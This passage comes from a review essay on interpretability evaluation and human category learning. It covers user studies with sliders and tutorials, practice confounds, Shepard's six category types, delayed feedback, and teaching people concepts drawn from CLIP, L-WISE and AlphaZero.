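Practice can't explain these differences, because each person saw only one kind of display and all three displays had the same number of pictures. Selection could be a problem, because the researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding: 9 from the examples group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. Removing confused people should improve the results of the groups that lost the most people, so the exclusions don't undermine the poor result for concepts, but they make the small lead of counterfactuals over examples less certain.

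### Sliders and tutorials

So far, people have only watched a model. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, let people operate one. A generative model *g* turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture or a curve *x* = *g*(*z*). The participant gets a slider for each number and a target *x*′, and has to move the sliders until

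*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

where *d* is the share of the picture that doesn't match. In the experiments with simple shapes and curves, ε was 0.1, so the match had to be at least 90%. The picture and the match update as the slider moves, which gives people feedback continuously.

Ross and colleagues compared two models that people controlled with sliders. In the hand-built model, the sliders controlled familiar properties such as size and rotation. In the other, a trained network called an autoencoder, each slider changed several things at once. Fifteen crowd workers used both models for shapes, completing 75% of the tasks with the hand-built model and 15% with the autoencoder. Another 15 used both for curves, completing 83% and 34%, respectively.

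People did only five tasks per model, but their performance still changed between the first two and the last two. It improved most consistently with the hand-built models and sometimes got worse with the autoencoders, probably because people gave up. Ross and colleagues count improvement as evidence that people understood the model. They expected people to learn what the sliders do by doing the task, provided that the sliders do something people can grasp. On this view, the test should measure learning that happens during it, and a concept counts as interpretable if people can learn it, even if they didn't already know it. One participant, working with a model of handwritten digits, could tell what some sliders did but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

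People can also finish the task without learning any concept. When participants couldn't work out what the sliders did, they watched the match percentage and moved one slider after another until the percentage stopped rising. This was slow, but it took so little thought that one said they could hold a conversation at the same time.

A simpler test, closer to the usual tests of single units, did worse at telling the models apart. People saw example pictures and had to say whether one hidden number was low, medium or high, with feedback after each answer. For curves, they scored 81% on the autoencoder and only 65% on the hand-built model. Interviews suggest that people were matching pictures by eye without asking what the number controlled. (The difference did not survive a strict correction for the large number of statistical tests, but it certainly gives no sign that the hand-built model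 was easier to understand.)

People may also learn from a model so they can do its task themselves. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, built tutorials from a simple model that detects fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. Some of the 480 participants read a list of guidelines. Others judged ten example reviews, and after each one saw the true label, the model's prediction and the ten words that most influenced that prediction. A control group had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

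People scored about 60% after a tutorial. Scores were higher with every kind of tutorial than with no training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for ten randomly chosen examples. The comparison with the control group shows that the tutorials taught people something, but not whether the highlighted words helped, because every tutorial with examples had them. Testing that would require another group that saw ten labelled reviews without highlighting.

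In earlier interviews with 16 students, seven of the 12 who had seen examples relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One of them said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." The Chicago cue makes sense because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. But all 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted certain words. They could apply part of the model's category without understanding what the words in it had in common.

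### When is the benefit just practice?

When people do a task first without explanations and then with them, gains from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanations unless a comparison group does the task without explanations both times. The user test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) still used this design. People classified 20 texts without explanations and then predicted the model's output with explanations.

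In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same order, asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers first without the model's own explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 15 correct answers in 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but luck or a second look at the questions could produce a gain that small. Confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, which is worrying if people use such explanations to decide how far to trust a model.

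A group without explanations shows how much people improve anyway. *Beyond Satisfaction*, from 2025, compared three groups, one of which got placebo explanations that contained no useful information. The figures are average errors, so lower is better:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

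Errors fell by 14.5% in the group with actionable explanations, but they fell nearly as much in the group without any explanations, so most of the improvement came from practice. The difference between the two groups' improvements probably understates the effect of the explanations, though, because people who had them were already doing better in the practice trials. In the test, they made 12% smaller errors than people without explanations.

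A control group can also reveal a benefit that a before-and-after comparison would miss. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles, and those with actionable explanations scored about the same in the test as in practice. That looks like no effect. But scores fell sharply in the groups with placebo explanations or none, so the explanations may have prevented a decline. (Only 70 people remained in the test data, down from 102 in practice, and the ones who left may have differed between groups.)

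The safest design trains separate groups and then tests everyone without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which one group trained with explanations, one without, and one with a heat map that showed only which parts of the picture draw attention. The last group controls for the possibility that any heat map makes people look more carefully. *VisionLogic* (2025) follows a similar plan. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) instead has each person work both with and without explanations, in a randomised order, and adjusts statistically for repeated exposure. This needs fewer people, but they keep what they learn from an explanation when they later work without one, which is why Lai and colleagues used separate groups.

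Feedback has limits too, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* showed in 2026. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify wiggly curves. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, but the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size. Participants saw heat maps marking the stretch that mattered, and the accuracy of the maps varied by group. After the training trials, people with fully correct heat maps scored 69% on the test. Those whose heat maps overlapped the right stretch by 70% scored 54%, and those with 55% overlap scored 53%, both close to guessing.

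Twenty trials of feedback taught people almost nothing unless something showed them where to look. Every group also had a heat map, so this experiment didn't quite test feedback alone, and a bad heat map may have drawn attention away from the right place. Feedback was enough in the 2017 experiment, perhaps because people could notice the patterns in the photographs for themselves.

People who learned to predict the simulated AI often couldn't describe the rule it followed. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heat maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Of those 23, 12 described the rule correctly afterwards, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 said they had found no pattern or mentioned only the heat map.

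## How quickly can people learn arbitrary categories?

Psychologists have measured for decades how fast people learn categories made up by an experimenter. When one visible feature decides the category, people stop making mistakes after about 12 trials with feedback. When they have to memorise the category of each of eight figures, they need about 160. Categories that depend on a blend of two features can take hundreds of trials, and late or missing feedback impairs learning most for these categories. Raters in interpretability tests usually see each unit in far fewer trials, but each trial shows them many labelled examples, so the trial counts can't be compared directly.

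### Eight figures, six types of category

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins set up the classic experiment in 1961. They used figures with three features, each with two values. If the features are shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small), there are 2³ = 8 figures. Four belong to category A and four to category B. A person sees one figure at a time, guesses its category and finds out whether the guess was right.

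There are 70 ways to choose the four figures in A. Many of these are the same problem with, say, colour and size swapped. If you count such versions as one, six types remain.

- In Type I, one feature decides. For example, all squares are in A and all triangles are in B.
- In Type II, two features matter together. Category A contains the black squares and the white triangles, and size is irrelevant.
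- In Types III, IV and V, one feature mostly decides, but there are exceptions. In one Type V problem, squares are in A and triangles in B, except that the small white square and the small white triangle trade places.
- In Type VI, all three features matter equally. Changing any one of them moves a figure to the other category, so stating a rule more or less means listing the figures.

The original experiment had only six participants, and its results were error totals, which don't show how learning progressed. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two problems, which gave 40 students per type. They continued until they had answered at least 32 trials in a row correctly or completed 400 trials.

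| Type | Trials 1–16 | Trials 17–32 | Trials 33–48 | Trials 65–80 | Average trials to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 79% | 98% | over 99% | 100% | 44 |
| II | 62% | 84% | 92% | 97% | 85 |
| III | 54% | 71% | 78% | 92% | 122 |
| IV | 58% | 71% | 78% | 85% | 127 |
| V | 53% | 67% | 77% | 89% | 134 |
| VI | 50% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 190 to 200 |

(The later columns count students who had already finished as making no more errors.)

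The last column seems to include the final run of 32 correct answers, because errors on Type I had practically stopped by trial 32. If we subtract that run, the average student made the last mistake around trial 12 for Type I, trial 53 for Type II, trials 90 to 100 for Types III to V, and trial 160 for Type VI. Only six of the 240 attempts reached 400 trials without success, four of them on Type VI.

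If a researcher had treated this as an interpretability test, with 48 trials per category and one pooled score, the score would have been 92% for Type I, 79% for Type II, between 66% and 69% for Types III to V, and 63% for Type VI. None of the students knew the categories at the start, so all accuracy above 50% came from learning during the session.

For Type I, the students already knew what a square was and only had to find out which familiar feature mattered. Learning the category "black squares and white triangles", which has no everyday name, took about four times as many trials. That result is probably a better guide than Type I to how long people need to learn a simple concept they didn't have before.

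It's a little surprising that people learn Type II more easily than Types III to V. In Type II, no single feature helps predict the category, whereas in the other three, shape alone predicts the category of most items. Several theories in which people learn by similarity, or by linking each feature to a category, predict the opposite order. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature in Type II, which they can't do in Types III to V.

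Nosofsky and colleagues tested this idea with ALCOVE, a computer model that stores the examples it has seen and classifies a new one by its similarity to them. In the usual form of the model, the similarity of two figures *x* and *y* is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* Σₖ αₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|)

where αₖ is the attention paid to feature *k*, and *c* sets how fast similarity falls as figures differ. If attention to size drops to zero, a large black square and a small black square become the same thing. The eight figures collapse into four, so there is half as much to learn. Of the models they compared, ALCOVE fitted the students' learning curves best.

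An arbitrary category can be easier to learn than Type VI. If you assign the eight figures by drawing lots, 6 of the 70 possible draws give Type I, another 6 give Type II, only 2 give Type VI, and the remaining 56 give Types III to V. Weighted by these odds, the trial counts average about 119. With so few figures, a random category usually has, by chance, some regularity that people can use.

The students also made fewer errors on their second problem than on their first, although the experimenters had told them the two rules were unrelated. The students may have learned a general strategy or just got used to the task, and raters who move from unit to unit could well do the same.

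### Rules and blends

Features in real images seldom have just two values. Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, describe experiments with discs whose stripes vary continuously in width and angle. Researchers can divide these discs into categories in two very different ways.

In a *rule-based* category, people can decide about each feature separately and then combine the decisions with words like "and" and "or". The simplest rule, such as "A if the stripes are narrow", uses one feature. A conjunction, such as "A if the stripes are narrow and steep", uses two.

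In an *information-integration* category, people have to blend the features before they decide anything. If *x* is width and *y* is angle, each on a scale from 0 to 100, the boundary might be

*x* + *y* = 100

with A on one side and B on the other. The formula is simple, but nobody sees width and angle in the same units, so people can't add them up. They usually can't put the category into words. Ashby and Valentin compare this to finding a tumour on an X-ray, which takes years of training, and which expert radiologists can only partly explain.

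According to Ashby and Valentin, healthy adults learn one-feature rules much faster than information-integration categories, even when one set of categories is the other rotated by 45 degrees and so equally well separated. Researchers therefore plan more training for information-integration categories. For example, *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization* describes an experiment with 100 training trials for the rule-based categories and 400 for the information-integration categories.

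After enough practice, however, the difference can become small. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) trained students for 600 trials on rectangles that varied in size and in the density of the green dots filling them. In the last 100 trials, students who got feedback after every answer scored 85% with a one-feature rule and 82% with an information-integration category, and the gap was not statistically significant. In two later experiments with the same kind of rectangles, students did worse with a conjunction (76% and 75%) than with an information-integration category (84% and 82%). It seems that people don't always find a rule, even when it can be stated in words.

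All these scores leave out people who were still below 60% at the end, so they describe only successful learners. With immediate feedback, at most four people in any of these groups of 20 to 24 missed that cutoff.

Ashby and Valentin report that with much more practice, the two kinds of category become indistinguishable in accuracy and speed. But the people in those experiments did almost 14,000 trials over 23 sessions, far more than in any interpretability study.

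### Categories with no pattern at all

In an *unstructured category*, the experimenter assigns distinct images at random, so neither a rule nor similarity helps. Crossley, Madsen and Ashby (2012), in *Procedural learning of unstructured categories*, report the first behavioural test of whether people learn such categories by deliberate memorisation, as they might learn a list of foreign words. They conclude that people who learn from feedback instead rely on procedural memory, the kind behind motor skills such as typing.

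One test for procedural memory is to swap the response buttons after training. Suppose you have learned to press the left button for A and the right button for B. If you know that a picture is an A, you only have to remember where the A button is now. But if you have learned "for this picture, press left", the swap undoes what you learned.

Ashby, Ell and Waldron (2003) found in *Procedural learning in perceptual categorization* that swapping the response buttons did not reduce accuracy for rule-based categories, but Ashby and Valentin report that it does for information-integration categories. In *A role for the medial temporal lobes in category learning*, Wang and Ashby (2020) cite several experiments, including one by Crossley and colleagues, for the finding that a swap hurts the performance of people who have learned procedurally. If this is right, people can sort pictures correctly without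 having formed anything you'd call a concept of the category.

Wang and Ashby ran a similar experiment with 12 abstract images, six of them "Good" and six "Bad". One of their two sets included eight images from Crossley and colleagues. Students trained in blocks of 48 trials until they got a whole block right or 45 minutes had passed. Even in the easiest condition, average accuracy was still rising after four blocks, or 192 trials, when each image had appeared about 32 times.

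Some students saw one image per trial and had to name its category. Others saw a Good image next to a Bad one and had to pick the Good one, the same format as the two-alternative forced choice in interpretability tests. Students learned better with pairs, for at least two reasons.

Each pair shows two images, so one piece of feedback tells people about both. Pairs are also easier to judge. Standard signal detection theory predicts that people with the same knowledge are √2 times as sensitive when comparing two items as when judging one, so someone who gets 70% right with single images should get about 77% right with pairs. Scores from single-image experiments, including the six-type experiment, therefore probably understate how much the same learning would raise a forced-choice score.

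(In one of Wang and Ashby's image sets, the two images in a pair were always mirror images of each other. Twelve images then make only six pairs, which cuts the amount to memorise in half. This may be why the advantage of pairs lasted longer with that set.)

### Memorising and generalising

People can memorise an unstructured category perfectly and still learn nothing about new items. If a coin flip decides each image's category, someone who has memorised the first 12 will still be right about the 13th only half the time.

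This gives a simple formula for the score on a test that mixes old and new items. If a share *r* of the test items are old, and the person remembers them with accuracy *a*, the expected score is

score = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · 0.5

If a person has seen half the items before, gets 95% of those right and guesses on the rest, their expected score is 72.5%. That score makes the unit look moderately interpretable, although the person knows nothing about the category beyond the items they memorised. If all the items are new, the expected score falls to 50%.

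Several of the experiments above don't test new items. The six-type experiment couldn't, since there were only eight figures and everyone saw them all. A student who scored 100% on Type II might have found the rule or memorised the eight answers. Wang and Ashby added a final block without feedback, but it used the same images in a different layout. Students who had trained on pairs now saw the images singly, and the others saw them in pairs. Those who had learned the images perfectly scored 86% on one set and 92% on the other. The scores show that memorised answers carry over to a new format, but the block didn't test new images.

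With the dot rectangles, students had hardly anything to memorise, because Edmunds and colleagues generated 600 of them for each student. The scores therefore already measure performance on new items.

Nunn, Creighton and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing*, used a design that more explicitly separates memory for particular examples from knowledge of the category. They made cartoon animals with ten two-valued features, such as a long or short neck and a straight or curly tail. Two opposite animals served as prototypes, and every other animal belonged with the prototype it resembled more. People trained on 20 animals, each shown four times with feedback, and then classified 28 animals, 22 of them new, without feedback. Someone who had only memorised the training animals would have had to guess on the new ones, unless the new animals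 reminded them of ones they knew.

Memorising examples can help people generalise. If the members of a category resemble one another, someone who remembers a few can classify new ones by their similarity to those, as ALCOVE does. People can also learn the structure of a category without trying. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, people had to remember which scene went with each training item, and treating similar scenes as equivalent would have led to wrong answers. They still learned the categories, and they classified the prototypes, which they had never seen, better than the items they had studied.

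A rater who tries only to remember which pictures were correct may still learn a unit's concept, as long as those pictures have something in common.

### Does withholding feedback stop learning?

A researcher might try to prevent learning during a test by delaying feedback, giving it in batches or leaving it out. How well this works depends largely on the kind of category.

Ashby and Valentin report that delaying feedback by just 2.5 seconds impairs learning of information-integration categories, while people learn rule-based categories equally well with delays of up to 10 seconds. A delay also impairs learning of unstructured categories when people see single images. With a 2.5-second delay, 12 of Wang and Ashby's 27 students failed to reach 60% accuracy within eight blocks (384 trials). When people saw pairs, 3 of 25 failed, and the delay had no significant effect on learning. Interpretability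 tests also use pairs, so a short delay may do little to stop raters from memorising answers.

Students who saw pairs did learn less with a different interruption, when they had to start a short memory task immediately after the feedback. Students who saw single images were not significantly affected. This suggests that people learning from pairs need a moment to think about the feedback.

Delayed feedback doesn't always make learning harder. In the experiment with cartoon animals, older adults learned less than younger adults when feedback came after half a second, but about as much when it came after six seconds.

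Edmunds and colleagues saved up the feedback instead. Half the students heard a tone after each answer, high if it was correct and low if it was wrong. The other half gave six answers in silence and then heard all their high tones, followed by all their low ones. These are the scores over the last 100 of 600 trials:

| Experiment | Category | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
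| 1, dots | One-feature rule | 85% | 84% |
| 1, dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| 2b, lines | Conjunction | 82% | 74% |
| 3a, dots | Conjunction | 76% | 72% |
| 3a, dots | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |
| 3b, dots | Conjunction | 75% | 72% |
| 3b, dots | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |

With the dot rectangles, deferring the feedback lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points for information-integration categories and by much less for rules. With lines that varied in length and angle, it lowered accuracy for conjunctions too. In experiment 2a, which also used lines, average accuracy fell from 82% to 71%, and the drop was as large for conjunctions as for information-integration categories.

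The 70% scores may overstate what people learned about the information-integration categories. The published distributions imply that someone could score about 75% in experiments 3a and 3b without combining features, by looking only at the rectangle's size and always putting the boundary in the right place.

The 70% score is below that, so it isn't evidence that people with deferred feedback learned to combine the two features. People with immediate feedback scored above 75%, so at least some of them must have combined the features.

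Excluding the people who failed also understates how much deferred feedback hurt learning. In experiment 3a, 11 of the 20 students with deferred feedback on the information-integration category were still below 60% at the end, so the 70% is an average over only the other nine. In experiment 3b, only 3 of 24 failed.

The deferred tones also carried less information, because students heard how many of their six answers were right but not which ones. This may be enough for testing a rule, since six high tones suggest that the rule works, but it is much less useful for linking particular images to particular answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of vaguer feedback. Raters in an interpretability study would get similar feedback if they received their score after each block without having individual answers marked.

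Even the one-feature rule was harder to learn with deferred feedback during the first 100 trials, although the difference had disappeared by the end. Edmunds and colleagues had not planned this comparison and advise caution about it. But most interpretability sessions are shorter than 100 trials, so the early effect may be more relevant to them.

Researchers can also show people items with their category labels instead of having them guess and get feedback. Psychologists call this observational training. Ashby and Valentin, citing a 2002 study by Ashby, Maddox and Bohil, report that people learn information-integration categories less well this way than from feedback, but that there is no such difference for rule-based categories.

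Reference images are a form of observational training because they come labelled as strong or weak. If a study removes feedback but keeps the reference images, raters can still learn any unit whose concept follows a simple rule. They would be worse at learning a unit that responds to a blend of features, such as texture and curvature.

People learn much less without feedback or labels. Ashby and Valentin report that they can still learn some rule-based categories (citing Ashby, Queller and Berretty, 1999), but that there is no evidence they can learn information-integration categories. Even simple rules are often too hard. In *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, Ell and Ashby (2011) found that performance was poor when items within a category varied noticeably on the feature that mattered, and that many participants did not work out which feature that was.

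Still, the choice of test items can itself teach people something. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* discusses this problem in a well-known study where people with amnesia studied distorted versions of one dot pattern and later picked out new versions about as well as people with healthy memories. The test items that belonged to the category all resembled that pattern, so people might have noticed the resemblance during the test, even if they remembered nothing from before. Laina and colleagues' query images could reveal a cluster in the same way.

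### One learning system or two?

Psychologists disagree about why feedback matters more for some categories than for others. The best-known theory is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), which Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998. According to COVIS, people have two learning systems. The verbal system tests rules and keeps the current one in working memory, so it still works when feedback is delayed. The procedural system uses a brief dopamine signal to link what people see to what they do, and it fails if the signal comes too late.

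Critics think one learning system may be enough and that information-integration categories are simply harder. In *Procedural interference in perceptual classification*, Nosofsky, Stanton and Zaki (2005) asked whether the button-swap results reflect the task's complexity rather than a separate kind of learning. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that a model that only stores examples can account for many results that look like rule learning, including the six types.

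The best argument against the difficulty explanation is that some disruptions have the opposite effect, hurting rule-based learning more than information-integration learning. Ashby and Valentin list several, including stress, lack of sleep and a second task that occupies working memory. If the two kinds of category differed only in difficulty, every disruption should hurt learning of the harder kind more. Ashby and Valentin also cite an experiment in which pigeons learned both kinds at the same rate, which would be odd if one kind were harder in itself.

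Many of the studies, however, compare a rule about one feature with a category that needs two. When Edmunds and colleagues used two features for both, the difference disappeared with lines but not with dots, and they conclude that neither theory easily explains this. It's also hard to tell from people's answers which strategy they used. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues compared 27 possible strategies and found that the strategy they identified depended heavily on which ones they considered and what data they had.

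The theories differ on what a rater might know without being able to say it, although the trial counts are the same whichever theory is right. In many two-system models, including the successful ones in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, the procedural system keeps learning while people follow a verbal rule. A rater could therefore get better at recognising a unit's images while still describing the unit wrongly. This might explain why some people in the 2026 experiment with wiggly curves predicted the simulated AI well and then described a wrong rule, although they could also have used a rule they found hard to put into words.

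### How does this compare with an interpretability session?

Evaluation sessions are often long enough for people to learn an arbitrary category. Raters in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment did 135 main trials, and the average student in the six-type experiment learned each type except VI in fewer trials than that. Sessions in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study had 40 trials, which would be enough to learn Type I and much of Type II.

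But these sessions covered many units, and raters saw each unit only one to three times. Judging by the table of six types, people would learn very little about a single category from three trials with feedback. This supports the earlier estimate that learning particular concepts added only a few points to those scores.

Paulo and Belrose saw each language model feature 10 to 20 times, apparently without feedback. In that range of trials, students learned Type I and had started to learn Type II. In the 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people had 50 trials with feedback on a single question. After about that many trials, students in the six-type experiment were getting more than 90% right on Type II and nearly 80% on Types III to V.

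People mostly can't learn information-integration or unstructured categories in 20 trials. Edmunds and colleagues trained people for 600 trials, and *Learning by moving*, a more recent experiment with striped discs, used the same number. Wang and Ashby's students were still improving after 192. If a unit responds to a blend that people can't describe, a low score after 20 trials doesn't show that they could never learn it.

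Counting trials also understates how many examples raters see. In the layout with nine strong and nine weak reference images, a rater sees 18 labelled examples before her first answer. Students in the six-type experiment needed 18 trials to see as many, and by then they were nearly perfect on Type I. The rater doesn't get to guess and be corrected, but that may not matter much for simple rules. She could learn an unfamiliar but simple concept during her first trial on a unit, and a study that shows each unit only once would not detect that she had just learned it.

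Categories of photographs could be harder or easier to learn than categories of the laboratory figures. The students had only three features to consider, while a photograph has countless features that might matter, so finding the right one could take much longer. But raters know far more about dogs, wheels and shorelines than the students knew about dotted triangles, so they have much less to learn when a unit is close to a familiar category.

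## Can people learn the concepts that neural networks use?

People can learn some of these concepts. In the most direct test, four chess grandmasters studied concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program, and the share of new puzzles in which they found the program's move rose from 25% to 47%. The experiment had no comparison group, though, so practice may account for some of the gain. Several related experiments taught people human-defined categories and used networks to predict or speed up the learning. People also fail to learn some features that a network learns easily, even when they have hundreds of trials and know what to look for.

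### Familiar concepts in new photographs

People can quickly learn which feature of a photograph matters if the feature is familiar. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, asked people to sort photographs as gifts for two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. The right answer depended on how metallic the object was for some people, how much it had to do with food for others, and how much it had to do with animals for the rest. Each person saw 120 different photographs and got feedback after every answer.

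The published coefficients imply that a typical person got about 64% right at the start, 76% halfway through and 84% at the end. This assumes that the researchers standardised the trial number, since the coefficients make little sense otherwise. In a second task, people chose between two photographs 60 times. After each choice they saw how many points each photograph was worth, which depended on the same features, and they learned to pick the more valuable one.

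Not everyone learned the concepts. The researchers excluded people who scored below 50%, which removed 7 of 98 in the first task and 17 of 99 in the second. Most of those excluded were probably guessing, and roughly as many guessers must have reached 50% by luck and stayed in. So perhaps a third of the people in the second task learned little or nothing.

Earlier researchers had derived these features from people's judgements of which objects are similar, not from a network that the study tested. Participants therefore already had the concepts "metal", "food" and "animal", and only had to learn which one determined a photograph's category.

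Demircan and colleagues then asked which networks would lead a simple learner to make the same choices as people. Each of 86 networks turned the photographs into lists of numbers. For each trial, a linear model learned from the numbers for all the earlier photographs and predicted the answer for the next one. The fit between these predictions and a person's actual choices was

*R*² = 1 − *L*(model) / *L*(random)

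where *L* measures how badly a set of predictions fits the choices. A value of 0 means that the network's numbers were no more help than random predictions.

All but one of the networks did better than that. Versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions, took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Most of these versions predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the correct answers, which is possible because people and CLIP made some of the same mistakes.

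When Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same collection of pictures, those that had learned from captions fitted people better than those that had learned from the pictures alone. So although CLIP networks learn from far more pictures than most others, that probably isn't the only reason they fit people well. The result suggests that training on language brings a network's concepts closer to ours, perhaps because captions record distinctions that people bother to put into words. However, the experiment didn't test whether people can learn any particular unit of CLIP.

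### Examples that suit the learner

How well people learn a concept also depends on the examples they see. In a test of single units, the network's activations determine the reference images, and an image that is typical for the network may not be typical for the rater.

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 480 people. Each person saw a grid of 36 blank cells or 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, with similar dinosaurs close together. The grid had hidden categories, each filling either one quadrant or one column. A machine teacher revealed the label of one item per category, and the person then labeled the rest in a single round.

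The teacher was a simple program, not a trained network. It looked for an example near the centre of each category on its own copy of the grid, in which the researchers had swapped some items. If a category fills the top left quadrant of the student's grid, an item near the centre of that category on the teacher's grid may sit at the edge of the quadrant on the student's, next to another category. The item's label is correct, but a student who assumes that neighbours belong together will extend the label to the wrong items.

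There were six levels of agreement between the two grids, with 20 people in each condition. Accuracy generally rose with agreement. When the categories were columns, the correlation was 0.86 for dinosaurs and 0.59 for blank cells, and only the first was statistically significant.

The article also concludes that a teacher who makes many mistakes but shares the student's view of the grid can be as good as an accurate teacher who sees the grid differently. This conclusion is less certain, because nobody in the experiment saw a wrong label and the researchers worked out the effect of mistakes afterwards.

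People had a different kind of trouble with columns. Several filled in the grid with patterns of tiles, and Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people strongly expect categories not to be columns. A column is about as simple as a quadrant and as easy to describe, so people's expectations can apparently make even a simple concept hard to learn.

In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues used a real network to choose and improve the pictures people learned from. People learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. They had 128 training trials with feedback, then 40 test trials with new, unaltered pictures and no feedback. The categories had made-up Greek names so that people couldn't use what they already knew about, for example, melanoma.

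The network's score for the correct category turned out to predict how hard people find a picture. The researchers used this in two ways. They started with the easiest 10% of pictures and gradually let in harder ones. They also altered the pictures slightly to raise the score. If *x* is the picture and δ the change to its pixels, they looked for the δ that maximises

*L*(correct, *x* + δ) − average of *L*(other, *x* + δ), with ‖δ‖ no larger than ε

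where *L* is the network's score for a category. The limit ε halved from one block of trials to the next, and the last two blocks used ordinary pictures. In one moth species, the change enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control group) | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with the strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
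| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| The same mix of easy pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, and easy pictures first | 60% | 47% |

Guessing gives 25% correct answers on both tasks. The gains of 33% to 72% that the article reports are increases in the margin above guessing. For skin lesions, the 72% gain is an improvement from 38% to 47% correct. The complete method also shortened training time by 20% to 23%, although everyone did the same number of trials.

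Practice can't explain these gains, because Talbot and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and gave all the groups equal practice. The gains came mostly from the clarity of the examples. Easy pictures worked at least as well in shuffled order, and combining the two methods was not significantly more accurate than using the better one alone.

Even categories that experts use can take a long time to learn when the differences are subtle. After 128 trials with feedback, people in the control group, who saw ordinary pictures, still got more than half of the moths and lesions wrong. This is slow learning compared with the laboratory figures.

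Clear examples also have a drawback. With strong changes, the harmless moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs, though real ones vary a lot. Similarly, raters who see only the reference images that activate a unit most strongly could learn a simpler concept than the one the unit represents. That would fit the sharp drop in scores when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images in 2023.

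The method also needed a network trained to resist tiny changes to its input. According to Talbot and colleagues, changes designed to help ordinary networks have little effect on people. So an ordinary network probably relies partly on details that people don't use, and a rater has little chance of learning these from a few examples.

### Concepts from inside a chess program

Humans defined the categories in all these experiments. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead took concepts from a network and taught them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any human, so it is a good place to look for chess concepts that people lack.

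A concept here is a direction in the network's internal activity, as with many of the units in interpretability tests. To find one, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero prefers in some position with a worse line that it also considered. They then searched for the simplest direction *v* that separates the two:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

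Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step *t* of the better line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of the worse one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, keeps most entries at zero. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many directions, most of which are useless for teaching. Some apply to only one position, and others represent ideas every strong player already knows. The researchers first restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since those are likely to involve something the program learned late. They then applied two filters.

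The first criterion was teachability. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions for a given concept. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on others. If the concept is useful, training on its positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

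The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the network's activity for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from *k* of these directions:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

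The novelty filter compares games, which show what people play but not everything they understand. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine individually familiar ideas. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square, because the pawn's new position makes a later queen sacrifice work. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

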